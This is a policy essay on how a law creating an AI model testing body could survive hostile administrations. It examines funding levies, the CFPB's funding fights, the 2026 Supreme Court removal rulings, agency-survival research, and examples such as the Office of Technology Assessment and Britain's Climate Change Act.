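Opponents could still attack the bureau's funding in two ways, the first of which was legislation. In 2025 Republicans included a cut to the bureau's funding cap in their budget reconciliation bill, which senators could not filibuster. According to Orrick's *Congress reduces CFPB's budget request cap following passage of reconciliation bill* (2025), the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on what such a bill may contain, rejected a cap of zero. Senators then proposed lowering the cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent, which became law and reduced the 2025 cap from $823 million to about $446 million. The reconciliation rules apparently prevented the Senate from closing the bureau by defunding it, but allowed the Senate to cut the cap nearly in half.

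The director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could also cut off its funding by not requesting it. In February 2025 President Trump made Russell Vought, his budget director, the bureau's acting head. Vought requested no more money, calling the bureau's reserves "excessive", and the bureau ran on those reserves for the rest of the year. The statute lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and that November the Justice Department argued that there were none because the Federal Reserve was running at a loss.

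In December 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected that reading. She held that the phrase means everything the Federal Reserve earns, according to American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* (2026). On 9 January 2026 Vought asked for $145 million for the next three months but told the Federal Reserve's chair that he disagreed with the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's CFPB Seeks $145 Million From Fed Following Court Order* (2026).

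In September a federal court in Oregon also ruled that the refusal to request funds was unlawful, in a case that Maryland and many other states brought. The ruling can be appealed. The Office of the Attorney General of Maryland's *Attorney General Brown Announces Win in CFPB Funding Lawsuit* says the refusal had jeopardised resources that the state uses against fraud. This matters to a drafter because a plaintiff in federal court needs a concrete injury. If the example AI law entitled every state to the testing body's results, states would have a better chance of being allowed to sue when the tests stopped.

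The bureau kept its funding but stopped most of its work. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in its December 2026 review *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* that the bureau had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations of companies and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It had started one new case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. Almost 40 percent of the staff left between January 2025 and July 2026.

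An agreement with the employees' union did more for the CFPB's remaining staff than the funding formula did. In July 2026 a judge approved a deal between the bureau and the union that pauses mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). The contract protects a regulator from its own leadership, and it works because the employees have jobs to lose and a union that can sue.

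The table compares the ways of paying for a testing body by what an opponent would have to do to cut off the money.

| Source of money | What cuts it off |
|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Either house declines to pass it |
| Money approved years ahead, like public broadcasting's | A new Act, which can avoid the filibuster |
| Trust fund that needs an appropriation, like the Nuclear Waste Fund | Either house declines to release it |
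| Transfer on request, like the CFPB's | The head of the agency does not ask, or a new Act |
| Automatic levy that the body may spend | A new Act, which can avoid the filibuster |

### A levy on AI developers

The Congressional Research Service notes that most other financial regulators outside the yearly budget are funded by fees from the firms they supervise or by investment income. The example AI law could fund its testing body the same way. Suppose the body needs $200 million a year, and the drafters have to choose what to charge for.

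Lawmakers might charge a levy on training. If companies carry out 20 training runs a year above the legal threshold, averaging 2 × 10²⁷ computing operations each, a levy of $5 million per 10²⁷ operations would cost $10 million for the average run and raise $200 million a year. But if engineers learn to train equally capable models with half the computing, the levy would raise only $100 million, and the models would need just as much testing. Companies could also avoid the levy by splitting a run into parts or moving it abroad.

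A levy on revenue is steadier. If the covered companies have $200 billion a year in AI revenue, a 0.1 percent levy raises $200 million, and the income grows with the industry. But a revenue levy misses a developer that gives its models away or uses its strongest ones only internally. A levy on profits would be worse, since a company can build a dangerous model while losing money. The European Union caps the supervisory fee it charges the largest online platforms at 0.05 percent of worldwide profit, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing.

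The drafters could instead fix the budget and divide it among the companies according to revenue, with a minimum charge for each large training run. Suppose the budget is $200 million and the biggest developer, which pays 30 percent of it, leaves the country. The oversight body would lose $60 million under a fixed rate, but under a fixed budget the other companies' bills would rise by about 43 percent to cover the shortfall.

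The statute would also have to let the body keep the money. Federal agencies must normally pay what they collect into the Treasury and may spend it only with an appropriation. The Act should make the levy available without further appropriation and bar the president's budget office from holding it back. The CFPB's statute does both, but its weak point was that the director had to request the money. An AI law could order the Treasury to transfer the money on the first day of each quarter without waiting for a request.

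### Whether the firms would own the regulator

An oversight body funded by the companies it oversees might hesitate to offend them. The standard example is the Office of Thrift Supervision. The same 1989 statute that broke the promises in *Winstar* created the office to supervise savings banks, and it depended on fees from those banks. A bank that disliked the office could switch to another regulator by changing its charter, and the office would lose its fees. Washington Mutual provided as much as 15 percent of the office's fee income. The office supervised it leniently, and in 2008 Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the office two years later.

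The danger came mainly from the banks' ability to switch regulators. An AI developer subject to a single federal testing body could not choose a more lenient one without moving its business outside that body's jurisdiction. A fixed budget also helps, because staff pay then does not depend on keeping any one company under the body's oversight.

Drug regulation shows a subtler kind of dependence. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that now cover most of the cost of reviewing new medicines at the Food and Drug Administration. In exchange the agency accepted deadlines, and it renegotiates the terms with the industry every five years before Congress renews them. Reviews became much faster. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than others, although the agency disputed their data. If they were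 right, the deadlines the companies had bargained for harmed the reviews, so the fees alone are not to blame.

Fees also gave drug companies a reason to defend the agency's budget, since too few reviewers meant slower approvals. AI developers might have the same reason to defend a body whose tests they had to complete before a release. The testing body would then have wealthy defenders that a tax-funded one would lack, but they would care more about quick tests than thorough ones. Congress could limit their influence by setting the levy without an expiry date, so that the companies had no regular renewal to bargain over.

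A permanent levy also removes elected members' yearly occasion to question how the body spends its money. Congress would find it as hard to defund a body that harassed small developers or served the president's friends as to defund a good one. Congress could keep some control by writing a cap into the Act and requiring the body's head to defend the budget at a public hearing each year. It could also order a full review every five years, provided the levy continued if Congress did nothing afterwards.

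## Independent agencies and political staying power

An automatic levy would give an AI testing body a steady income, but a president could still appoint a head who refused to test anything. For ninety years Congress guarded against this mainly by limiting the president's power to dismiss regulators, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court removed most of that protection.

### The power to dismiss

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has the classic design of an independent agency. Congress created it in 1914 with five commissioners, who serve seven-year terms that end at different times, so a new president inherits some of them. No more than three may belong to one party. The statute also gave them removal protection, which meant the president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

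In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving any of the reasons the law allowed for removal. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It reasoned that the commission's work resembled a legislature's or a court's, so its members exercised no part of the president's executive power. Congress later created dozens of similar agencies.

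In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which had to follow the 1935 decision. She lost on 29 June 2026 in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), where six justices to three overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts's argument runs roughly as follows:

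1. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed.
2. Nobody can do that alone, so the president acts through officers. They exercise the president's power and have none of their own.
3. Voters can hold the president responsible for those officers only if the president controls them, which requires the power to dismiss them at will.
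4. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. All of this is executing the law.
5. Congress therefore cannot protect its commissioners from dismissal.

Roberts relied heavily on a 1789 debate in the first Congress. While setting up the first departments, Congress deleted a clause granting the president the power to dismiss their heads, because the clause's critics thought he already had it. Roberts also relied on a 1926 decision that upheld President Wilson's firing of a postmaster without the Senate's consent. To the objection that Congress had built much of the government on the 1935 ruling, he answered that protecting officials from removal insulates agencies from the president but not from politics, because it makes them more dependent on Congress.

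Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Kagan and Jackson, replied that the Constitution does not mention dismissal. In her reading, the House in 1789 debated whether the president could dismiss officers at all, not whether Congress could limit the grounds, and the postmaster case concerned a law that gave the Senate a veto over dismissals. She thought elected politicians should choose between presidential control and stability, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted laws that put stability first.

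Her most useful point for anyone drafting an AI law is that the other safeguards depend on removal protection. Without it, a president can defeat a party-balance rule by firing every commissioner from the other party, and can end a fixed term at any time. The FTC had two members left when she wrote.

Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the result. Congress may have given these agencies wide powers to write rules and judge disputes because it believed they would be independent, and the president now effectively controls those powers. Congress granted them by simple majority, but taking them back would require a new law, which would need two thirds of each house if the president vetoed it. If the example AI law let its testing body decide which models count as most capable, the president would control that decision too, and a bare majority in Congress could not take it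 back over a veto.

### The Federal Reserve exception

The Supreme Court decided a second dismissal case, *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the same day. In August 2025 President Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve whose term runs to 2038. The head of a housing agency had accused her of obtaining better mortgage terms in 2021 by claiming two homes as her main residence. The Federal Reserve's statute allows dismissal only "for cause". The Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continued.

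Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, held that judges may review whether a cause is good enough, and that the bar is substantial. Whether a cause meets it depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The president had also violated the statute by giving Cook no proper chance to answer the charge. She was entitled at least to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline.

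After ruling the FTC's protection unconstitutional, the Court had to explain why the Federal Reserve's was not. Roberts relied on history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791, and its directors answered only to private stockholders. The president appointed just five of the 25 directors of the Second Bank, chartered in 1816. Alexander Hamilton had argued that people would not trust a bank if they suspected politicians of running it for short-term ends. Roberts concluded that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition.

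Several justices thought the two rulings were hard to reconcile. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that Justice Barrett complained of "serious tension" between them, and that Justice Thomas would have struck down the governors' protection from removal if he had reached the question. Justice Sotomayor, who joined the majority in *Cook*, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why independence should be lawful only for agencies that influence monetary policy.

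Cook's job is still not safe. Roberts declined to define "cause" fully, and no court has decided whether the mortgage accusation is true. In Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings*, former Treasury official Graham Steele said it was unclear whether a second attempt to fire a governor would succeed.

### Designing an AI body after the two rulings

An AI testing body would struggle to qualify for the same exception. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for a founding-era equivalent before it allows another one, and the federal government had no technology inspectorate in 1791, when Congress chartered the First Bank. The best early parallel is probably the Steamboat Act of 1838, which Congress passed after a series of boiler explosions. Under the act, federal district judges, not the president, chose the hull and boiler inspectors. But the act came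 almost half a century after the First Bank, and in 1852 Congress put supervisors chosen by the president over the system.

Placing the body inside the Federal Reserve would not help either. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is formally part of the Federal Reserve, yet the Supreme Court held in 2020 that the president could dismiss the bureau's director at will.

A body with no executive power is a better prospect. Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, citing *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". An AI testing office inside Congress could examine models, publish the results and advise committees, and the president would have no say over its director. It could not write binding rules, fine a company or block a release.

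The drafters would then need somebody else to make companies submit their models. If the Justice Department had that job, a president could tell it to bring no cases. The statute could instead allow lawsuits by state governments or by a hospital that had bought an untested model. Enforcement would then continue under a hostile president, but only where those plaintiffs could show an injury and afford a lawyer.

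A tribunal is another possibility, since *Slaughter* left open whether Congress may protect judges of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, from removal. The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* (2026) treats the independence of adjudicators generally as an open question. But Roberts counted the FTC's in-house decisions as executive, so Congress probably could not protect the members of a panel that decided whether a company could release a model.

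It is also unclear whether the engineers who run the tests are protected from dismissal. An article in Lawfare argues that the decision is best read as applying only to the heads of agencies, but concedes that Roberts did not say so. The Regulatory Review suggests that lower-ranking officials may keep their protection because they answer to superiors whom the president can dismiss. Gorsuch pointed out that presidents can also remove the usual civil service protection by reclassifying jobs as policy-making, and that a 2026 rule did this to tens of thousands of positions.

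If Congress wrote removal protection into the AI law anyway, judges would probably strike down that clause and leave the rest in force, as the Court has done in earlier cases. The body would keep testing under a head whom the president could fire.

### Rules that make inaction expensive

Congress can still regulate how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists two kinds of rules that seem to remain available. A quorum rule stops a commission from acting with too few members, and a supermajority rule for commissioners can require at least one vote from the minority party.

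Both devices block action, but the danger for a testing body is usually inaction. A president could disable it by leaving seats empty until it lost its quorum. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces the campaign finance laws, needs four members to act. It lost its quorum in the spring of 2025 and could no longer vote to open investigations, so the loss did not harm the people it regulates.

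The Export-Import Bank, a federal lender that helps foreign buyers pay for American goods, had the same problem from 2015 to 2019. Without a quorum, it could not approve any deal above $10 million. Boeing and General Electric wanted those deals and lobbied for years to fill the seats, and the Senate confirmed enough members in May 2019. The Federal Election Commission's lack of a quorum stopped only enforcement, not business.

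The example AI law could copy the bank's position by forbidding companies to release a covered model until the body has finished testing it. If the body had no members, no new covered model could be released, and developers would press the president to appoint some. The drafters could reserve the supermajority rule for decisions that weaken the law, such as raising the computing threshold. A hostile president would then do best to appoint people who approve every model immediately.

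Neither of the June rulings applies outside the federal government. State constitutions determine whether a governor can fire a state regulator, and Parliament can protect an official however it likes. Britain's chief public auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, serves a single ten-year term, and only a vote of both houses can end it early. A British AI Act could give the same protection to the head of the testing body.

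### Laws that create their own defenders

In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs describe three ways for politicians to make a policy last without any formal bar to repeal. They can pass laws that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents. They can change who belongs to the political community, for example by admitting new states or changing citizenship rules. Or they can move decisions to an agency or court that is likely to agree with them. *Slaughter* has made this third method less reliable for federal agencies, so supporters of AI oversight depend more on having allies who would lose something if it were repealed.

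William Eskridge and John Ferejohn give more weight to public acceptance. In *Super-Statutes* (2001) they argue that a few statutes gain a standing close to that of the Constitution. Such a law sets up a new framework for an area of policy, "sticks" in public culture over time, and then influences how judges read other laws. Their examples include the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Each became a super-statute only after officials had applied it for years, opponents had fought it, and later Congresses had reaffirmed it, often with the opponents' votes.

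The theory is better at explaining why a law lasted than at predicting which laws will last, because a law must last to meet its definition. A law that meets the definition can also lose in court. In 2006 Congress renewed the main parts of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which protects minority voters, by 390 votes to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula that decided which states needed federal approval for new voting rules. The independent agency was similarly well established until the Court ended the arrangement.

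Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) gives a more practical account, following several American reforms after Congress passed them. He finds that passing a law by a large majority does little by itself to make it last. Reforms last when they break up the organisations that supported the old policy and lead businesses to invest in the new one. Congress deregulated air fares in 1978, and at the end of 1984 it closed the board that had set them. By then new airlines had entered the market and the old ones had rebuilt their networks around hub airports, so few companies wanted the old system back.

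The Tax Reform Act of 1986, by contrast, cut tax rates and paid for the cuts by closing loopholes. Both parties supported it, but the millions of taxpayers who gained hardly noticed, and the industries that had lost their loopholes lobbied until Congress created new ones. In 1988 Congress added protection against very large medical bills to Medicare and charged wealthier pensioners extra for it. Many of them already had similar coverage from former employers, and they protested so loudly that Congress repealed the law the next year.

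AI testing looks more like tax reform than airline deregulation, because the public would gain and a few companies would pay.

### How often agencies die

The best-known early study of how long government agencies last suggested that they rarely disappear. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman identified 175 organisations within the federal departments he examined in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85 percent, still existed in 1973.

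This method overstates survival. Many of the organisations that existed in 1923 were already old, so they had passed the years when they were most likely to be closed. The comparison also misses any agency that opened and closed between the two dates, such as the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of people from 1935 to 1943. Kaufman also counted an organisation as surviving if it continued as a group of people, even if its name or duties had changed.

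David Lewis corrected for the first two problems by tracking agencies from their creation. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), he studied federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and estimated that 62 percent had ended. Agencies were more likely to end when their political opponents took power. In a 2004 article, he found that agencies insulated from the president lasted longer than others. That finding comes from a period when removal protection was lawful, so it may be a poor guide to federal agencies created after *Slaughter*. Congress may also have insulated the agencies it cared about most, which would have lasted longer anyway.

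An agency's risk of being closed also depends on its age. Daniel Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, assume that politicians judge an agency by its failures, which are rare. Because closing an agency is hard to undo, politicians first wait to see how it performs. Carpenter and Lewis therefore expect the risk of closure to be low at first, rise as evidence comes in, and fall again once the agency has a long record without disasters. Data on agencies created since 1946 fit this pattern. For an AI testing body, the risk would peak some years after its creation, probably under a different president from the one who signed the law.

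Berry, Burden and Howell studied programmes instead of agencies in *After Enactment* (2010). They tracked spending on about two thousand federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and estimated each one's yearly risk of cuts or closure. A programme was more likely to lose money or end when the party balance in Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created it. A law passed with votes from both parties should therefore be safer, although part of the effect may be that popular programmes attract votes from both sides.

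None of these studies measures whether an agency is still doing its job. All of them would count the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as surviving, although it has closed most of its examinations.

### A statute without an office

The Office of Technology Assessment shows that an agency can disappear completely without a repeal. Congress created it in 1972 to advise members on science and technology. Because it was part of Congress, no president could interfere with it. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, governed it. It had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of roughly $22 million a year.

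Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and cutting Congress's own budget was an easy way to begin. They gave the Office of Technology Assessment only enough money for the next year to cover the cost of closing, and it shut in September 1995. The 1972 Act that created the office remains in force. In 2019 House Democrats proposed $6 million to restart it, but the final budget left the money out.

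The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 is a discouraging precedent for a testing office inside Congress, the design that best survives *Slaughter*. Party balance did not protect the office. Bruce Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) describes how it stayed neutral to keep the trust of members who disagreed with each other. Neutrality made its reports credible, but it also meant that no interest group would lose much if they stopped. An automatic levy would at least have funded the office without a yearly vote.

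### The institute that changed its name

The US AI Safety Institute had less legal protection than the Office of Technology Assessment and has done better. The Commerce Department set it up inside an existing standards agency after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In 2024 the institute agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models, but bills to establish it by statute failed. Its director left soon after President Trump revoked the order.

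In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The new centre would focus on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, examine foreign AI systems, and resist burdensome rules abroad. He did not need a vote in Congress because there was no statute to change.

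The institute survived by Kaufman's definition, and so did some of the testing, as its 2026 agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI show. This is most likely because security officials wanted to know what the models could do, and the companies preferred voluntary tests to compulsory ones. But a secretary can change the centre's priorities again at any time. A statute would have fixed at least a list of required tests, and a new administration that wanted to drop one would have had to go to Congress or defend itself in court.

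### Britain's Climate Change Act

The Climate Change Act 2008 is probably the best example of a law that binds ministers for decades but leaves Parliament free to change it. It required the government to cut Britain's net greenhouse gas emissions to 80 percent below their 1990 level by 2050. Ministers must set a limit on emissions for each five-year period, about twelve years in advance, and publish plans for meeting it. An independent committee advises on the limits and reports on progress every year, and ministers must respond. The Commons passed the bill by 463 votes to 3.

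The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 outlasted the Labour government that introduced it and fourteen years of Conservative-led governments, one of which raised its emissions target to net zero in 2019. The courts have enforced parts of it. The High Court ruled in 2022 that the government's climate plan did not meet the Act's requirements, and ruled against the replacement plan in 2024. Ministers had to write a new plan each time.

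The Act did less to protect individual policies. In September 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, postponed a ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035 and said he would still meet the legal target. The Act has also lost its wide support. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it, which would take an ordinary vote of both houses. The Act has lasted about as long as Berry, Burden and Howell's findings suggest, since it is now in danger because one of the two main parties no longer supports it.

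A British AI Act could copy the parts that worked: a fixed duty on ministers, a public body that reports on whether they have met it, and a deadline for ministers to respond. These would make it easier to see when ministers neglect the duty and give campaigners a basis for going to court.

### Who would fight for AI testing

If Patashnik is right, the drafters of the example AI law should ask who would lose money or have their plans disrupted if it were repealed. A law under which government staff run every test creates few such people. If the law licensed private laboratories to do the routine tests, those laboratories would lobby to keep it.

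AI developers may defend a rule they have already paid to meet. In 2018 American power companies asked the government to keep limits on mercury pollution that many of them had once opposed, because they had spent more than $18 billion on compliance and did not want regulators to reopen the question. In 2019, when the Trump administration moved to weaken car emission standards, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed to stricter ones with California, while General Motors and Toyota sided with the administration. Industries split over regulation when some firms have planned around it. But AI testing costs recur with each model, so a developer would save money as soon as the duty to test ended. A testing law would gain more defenders if it required large upfront investments, such as secure facilities where testers can examine a model.

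The table sets out how much help each group could offer against the three ways of undoing the law.

| Group | Repeal | Hostile head | Loss of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private testing laboratories | Strong opposition, because their fees would end | Little opposition while the fees continue | Little, if developers pay them directly |
| Insurers that price cover by test results | Some, though they could demand tests in their own contracts | Some, because unreliable results would cost them money | Some |
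| The body's staff | Little, because they are few | Some, through a union or by speaking out | Some, through a union |
| State governments | Divided by party | Lawsuits, if the law entitles them to the results | Lawsuits, on the same condition |
| Developers that have already complied | Divided | Little, because easy tests suit them | Strong, if they cannot release a model without a test |

The laboratories and insurers are small next to the AI companies, so their lobbying would help the public body most when those companies disagreed among themselves. Insurers might even make the public body seem unnecessary by arguing that a private certificate was enough.

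Control by the executive remains the hardest problem. If the body's head approved every model within a day, the laboratories would keep their fees, developers would get fast approvals, and the levy would still arrive each quarter. Insurers, hospitals and other buyers, and state governments would have the most reason to object, because they rely on the results being true. The drafters could help them by requiring the body to publish its methods and results for each model, so that outsiders could repeat a sample of the tests and show when it had passed a model it should have failed.
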